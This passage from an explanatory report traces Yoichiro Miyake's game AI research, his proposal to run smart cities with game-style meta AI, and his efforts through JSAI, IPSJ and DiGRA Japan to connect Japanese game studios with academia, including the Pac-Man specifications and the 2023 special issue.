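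Miyake acknowledges that the result probably comes from a difference between the two descriptions. The MCS-AI text explained links among all three AIs, while the older text had no link between meta AI and navigation AI. He also counted an idea as using an AI if it mentioned the AI by name, so the experiment largely measured whether people repeated what they had just read. The experiment does show that developers can understand the model quickly and apply it to a familiar game. To find out whether the model leads to better designs, Miyake would have needed people to judge the ideas without knowing which text had prompted them, or preferably to play some of them.

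### From games to cities

Miyake would like to use the same three AIs to run a smart city, one that manages its services with sensors and software. Their roles would carry over directly from games, with the meta AI overseeing the city, character AIs controlling individual robots or vehicles, and the spatial AI analysing streets and buildings. The city is a proposal in the thesis's chapter on the model's future development, whereas the version in *Final Fantasy XV* is a finished system that millions of players could test.

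The thesis gives good reasons to expect problems when the model is used outside closed games. Miyake designed it for games up to the size of open worlds. In a closed game, only people's behavior is uncertain, but the meta AI still cannot fully model the player. Outside a closed game, it cannot fully model the world either, and the spatial AI's representation of its surroundings also becomes unreliable. Miyake gives the example of online social games, where a meta AI cannot recognize the real relationships between users and bring them into the game.

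A city is harder to map accurately than a game world. The *Final Fantasy XV* team changed its world almost every day, so software rebuilt the navigation mesh every night from the studio's own data to match the game again by morning. No city, however, has a complete record of its parked lorries, roadworks and crowds. The meta AI would also have much less power in a city. In a game it can create an enemy, change the weather or send a character across the map, but most of what moves in a city is people, who don't have to follow its orders.

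A simulated city would be a sensible step in between. Researchers could first give the spatial AI a perfect map and test whether the three AIs coordinate traffic or deliveries better than existing systems. They could then introduce map errors and simulated residents who ignore instructions, and measure how much of the advantage remains.

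## How has he used academic societies to connect the two fields?

For a long time in Japan, methods did not pass easily between universities and game studios because people on each side had difficulty finding out what the other had done. Many computer scientists looked down on games, and studios left few written records of their AI that researchers could use.

### Why was exchange so difficult?

Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher known for his work on shogi, wrote his first shogi program in the late 1970s. In a 2023 column for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ), he recalls that nobody could choose games as a research subject by the time he reached graduate school. He took his doctorate in image recognition and robots instead, and worked on shogi programs "secretly at home", as he put it in Acaric's *From the Winter Age of AI, to the Frontier*. He was past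 30 before he made this work public. Even then, the office at his national laboratory phoned him when he tried to buy shogi books from his research budget and made him write a justification.

Games were a normal subject abroad. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon had written about chess when AI was just beginning, and international computing conferences often staged matches between chess programs. Matsubara says that when one of these conferences came to Japan, the hosts refused to hold the match because they thought it would discredit the field. He says this prejudice caused Japan's late start in AI and faded in the 1990s as the older generation retired. IPSJ set up a research group on games in 1999, and Matsubara was a vice president of the society by the time he wrote the column.

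At the time, researchers who wanted to study video games had trouble finding out how the AI in them worked. In his 2012 paper, Miyake describes a few books on the subject but says that most of the material was scattered over the internet and much of it was not in papers. He responded with a list of 23 research topics, from pathfinding to machine consciousness, with a short explanation of each and readings for most. The reading list illustrates the problem, since ten of its two dozen or so items are talks from the Game Developers Conference, and Miyake wrote or co-wrote four of the six items in Japanese.

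Japanese studios also lost much of their own knowledge. In *Researching AI Technologies Created in Japan in the 1980s and 1990s*, Miyake argues that Western studios usually built general technology first and then made games with it. Japanese studios designed the game first, invented whatever AI it needed, and dropped the technique afterwards because they thought it was useful only for that game. Most of their design documents from the period have disappeared. By contrast, the American studio id Software released the source code of *Doom* and *Quake*, and the *Quake* engineer Michael Abrash published a book on how the techniques worked.

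### DiGRA Japan and the history of early game AI

Miyake was a director of DiGRA Japan by January 2019. Over three years he interviewed people who had made AI for Japanese games in the 1980s and 1990s, partly for the association's oral history task force and partly for a video game website. He used the interviews and the surviving design documents to write what he describes as the first overall history in English of AI inside Japanese games.

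One of his cases is the mahjong game *Gambler Jiko Chushinha* (1987). Its AI chooses moves by giving each combination of tiles a numerical value that changes with the state of the game. It uses only information that a human player could see. Yoichi Miyaji, then president of the studio Game Arts, spent a year and a half adjusting the values, and says he played thousands or tens of thousands of test games.

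Another case is Job-Controller, which Shoichi Fukatani wrote at Namco around 1980. It ran each thing on the screen as a separate object, so a programmer could add a new enemy by writing its behaviour without changing the main program. Fukatani also held lectures for the development staff on how it worked. Miyake calls it the world's first game engine, but his evidence is mainly an interview with a former Namco programmer. He does not compare it with other companies' internal tools of the time, and if those companies kept records as badly as he says, it would be hard to know who was first.

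Yukihito Morikawa, who made *Astronoka*, came to games from computer graphics for television. He told Miyake that he began by reading every AI book he could get at the Kinokuniya bookshop in Shinjuku, where the subject filled three shelves. During that half-year of study, he came up with the ideas for *Astronoka* and for *Kumauta*, in which a bear writes songs. At least one studio therefore learned about academic AI from books, without help from an academic society. The history also gives a third date for *Astronoka*, 1999, so the record is still unreliable.

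Miyake concludes that these early systems had little influence on game AI abroad because nobody had described them in English. His explanation is convincing for the code but less so for the design, because foreign developers could play the games and watch what the enemies did. Miyake himself writes that countless games in the style of *Pac-Man* followed it.

### The Pac-Man specifications

Miyake has worked mainly through the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. In January 2019 its journal published his interview with Toru Iwatani, the designer of *Pac-Man*, along with the game's provisional specification from June 1979 and the final one from June 1980. Iwatani was by then a professor at Tokyo Polytechnic University and had been president of DiGRA Japan in 2016 and 2017.

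The two specifications show how the monsters gained their personalities. The first has only one kind of monster. They were all red and chased Pac-Man, so they ended up in a line behind him and the way ahead was always safe. Iwatani asked the programmer, Shigeo Funaki, to find a way to spread them around Pac-Man, and Funaki gave each of the four its own way of moving. The final version is also easier for players who have just lost a life, because only one monster comes out at first.

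Iwatani also told Miyake about an experiment with difficulty. An arcade had two *Pac-Man* machines, and one was switched to the harder overseas setting. It earned 2,000 yen more a day because games ended sooner and the next player could pay. Iwatani calculated that the difference would be 60 billion yen for 100,000 machines running 300 days a year. A year after *Pac-Man*, he worked out a system that would measure a player's accuracy and progress and adjust the difficulty during play.

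He had since seen a flaw in it. If a game gets harder every time the player improves, the player never gets to enjoy being good at it, and regular customers often come for an easy hour at a level they have mastered. This suggests that adaptive difficulty shouldn't aim to match the player's skill at every moment. Researchers could test this by keeping the game easy for some players for a while and seeing whether they come back more often.

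Iwatani said that nobody around him used the term AI in those days, and that he learned from Miyake that people saw his work as AI. Calling *Pac-Man* the origin of game AI is therefore an interpretation made decades later. It is reasonable, given how the monsters work together, but Iwatani was trying to make a chase exciting and was not thinking of contributing to AI.

### Papers and posts at JSAI

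Miyake had been bringing developers into the journal for some time. In March 2017 he introduced a special issue of JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Vol. 32, No. 2) called "AI in Game Industry". It included an article by Miyake and 14 colleagues on the AI of *Final Fantasy XV*, and an interview with Yutaka Saito, the creator of *Seaman* (1999), a game in which the player speaks aloud to a strange creature. Saito argued that conversation programs should stop relying on the grammar of written language because speech has its own rules, some of which involve its melody.

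The 2019 interview lists Miyake as a member of the journal's editorial committee, responsible for its cover. An undated profile from the event organiser Pivot Tokyo lists him in the higher posts of vice chair and senior editor. It also reports that his 2020 paper on the general model of game AI won the society's best paper award for that year. The paper appeared in JSAI's research transactions, where an account of a commercial game is judged alongside ordinary academic work, so the award is better evidence of academic recognition than an invited magazine article would be.

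### Eight companies in one issue

Miyake's most ambitious attempt to get studios to write for academics came in September 2023, when he introduced a second special issue, "The Expansion of AI Applications for Digital Games". With his introduction, it fills about 70 pages of JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol.38 No.5 (Sep. 2023)* (2023). Miyake's slides from May 2026 match each article to a company:

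| Company | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Koei | AI of the strategy game *Nobunaga's Ambition: Taishi* | 6 |
| Capcom | Game AI for the player's experience and for development problems in *Exoprimal* | 8 |
| Bandai Namco | Making a living online world in *Blue Protocol* | 8 |
| Sony AI | Reinforcement learning in Gran Turismo Sophy | 9 |
| Cygames | Virtualization and generative AI in game development | 8 |
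| DeNA | AI for *Gyakuten Othellonia* | 9 |
| Morikatron | "We Are AI Sommeliers", by Morikawa | 5 |
| Square Enix | AI in *Dragon Quest IV*, from two interviews with its creators | 14 |

Several of these companies compete directly with Square Enix, where Miyake worked, but still wrote for an issue he introduced. The issue also addresses part of the problem he described in 2012, because a researcher can buy one volume, in a bookshop or for Kindle, and cite articles by named developers about named games instead of hunting for slides.

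The companies shared different kinds of information. Koei, Capcom and Bandai Namco each wrote about the AI of one game, which is the knowledge that Miyake says Japanese studios used to throw away. Sony AI had published its racing results in *Nature* the year before, so researchers already knew the main findings. Square Enix's article is the longest, but it is about *Dragon Quest IV*, which came out in 1990, and a company risks little by discussing the AI of a game that old. Square Enix had been more open in 2017 about *Final Fantasy XV*, which had gone on sale only a few months earlier.

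An article is also much less useful than a working game. Someone who reads about the AI in *Exoprimal* can borrow an idea, but would need Capcom's code to rerun the system or test a different method in its place.

The group of contributors has grown, from five articles after the introduction in 2017 to eight in 2023, but Morikawa and Yohei Hase wrote for both issues. Hase covered a general-purpose game AI engine in 2017 and *Blue Protocol* in 2023.

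### Talks to developers, engineers and students

Miyake also chairs the game AI group of the International Game Developers Association's Japan chapter, whose members work in the industry. He spoke on social simulation and digital games at the group's seventh seminar, in 2010. He put the slides on the chapter's website and listed them in his 2012 paper, so academics could use them too.

In 2018 he gave a keynote at IPSJ's Software Engineering Symposium. In the abstract, he argues that if studios want AI to help with development, they need to change how they build games. A game should contain a description of itself that an AI can read, so that a testing program can interpret the state of the whole game and test it from inside. Without this description, a program that finds a character stuck behind a door may be unable to determine whether the door is broken or the character is supposed to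 look for a key.

In June 2023 he spoke to academics twice. At JSAI's annual conference, he presented research on using machine learning to generate game content such as levels, in a session that four other people had organised. Three weeks later, he gave an overview of the industry's methods at an international summer school on game AI, with slides titled *Game AI in Game Industry* (2023).

On 28 April 2026 Miyake, a visiting professor at Kyoto Tachibana University, lectured there to about 70 people, mainly first-year students, in Matsubara's introductory robotics course. Matsubara, who once had to hide his work on games behind research on robots, was now using game AI to teach robotics. According to Washinmura's *Kyoto Tachibana University Hosts Special Lecture by Game AI Pioneer Yoichiro Miyake* (2026), Miyake compared the design of a game character's mind with the design of a robot's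 brain, and students asked how to give a character a personality.

### What did the work achieve?

Miyake's work has led to publications that are hard to imagine without it, especially the *Pac-Man* specifications and the 2023 special issue. It is much harder to show that researchers or studios then did anything differently. Posts, lectures and special issues are evidence of activity but not of that effect. Better evidence would be a laboratory that built on one of the company articles, or a studio that changed its AI because of a paper it found through JSAI.

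In March 2026, IPSJ's magazine ran a column in which Shinpei Ogata of Shinshu University recommended a book on the AI of *Final Fantasy XV*. He thought it worked both as a fan book and as an introduction to the technology, and that it would show aspiring game developers what they need to learn. This suggests that the material has reached academics, but as something to teach from rather than a basis for new research.

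In December 2021 Miyake and Ishimasa (石政) proposed smart cities organised around a meta AI at a conference on infrastructure planning. They had a numerical simulation and planned to move it into a 3D model of the streets around Shinagawa Station in Tokyo, built in the game engine Unity. Each road would offer a certain level of service, and simulated citizens would benefit when they used it. The proposal applied an idea from game AI to civil engineering, although Miyake introduced it there himself, and his 2026 slides still show the 3D version as a plan.

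The Pivot Tokyo profile lists Miyake on the steering committee of IPSJ's game informatics group, so a wider effect of his work might be visible there. *The IPSJ game informatics*, a short activity report covering events up to 2024, describes a growing group whose members mostly study shogi, Go, mahjong and the mathematics of games such as Nim. Now that programs beat the best players at shogi and Go, more members are studying how people can learn from AI. The group's 2024 tournament included curling, a board game with hidden pieces and toy racing cars on a real track. The report does not mention the AI of characters in commercial games.

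Attitudes to games have improved since Matsubara was a student, but Miyake deserves only limited credit. Matsubara says the change came with a new generation of researchers in the 1990s, and IPSJ founded its group five years before Miyake made his first game. The practical obstacles that Miyake tackled have lasted longer. In August 2026, 14 years after he published his list of research topics, he was still telling developers that very few university laboratories could study the AI of digital games.
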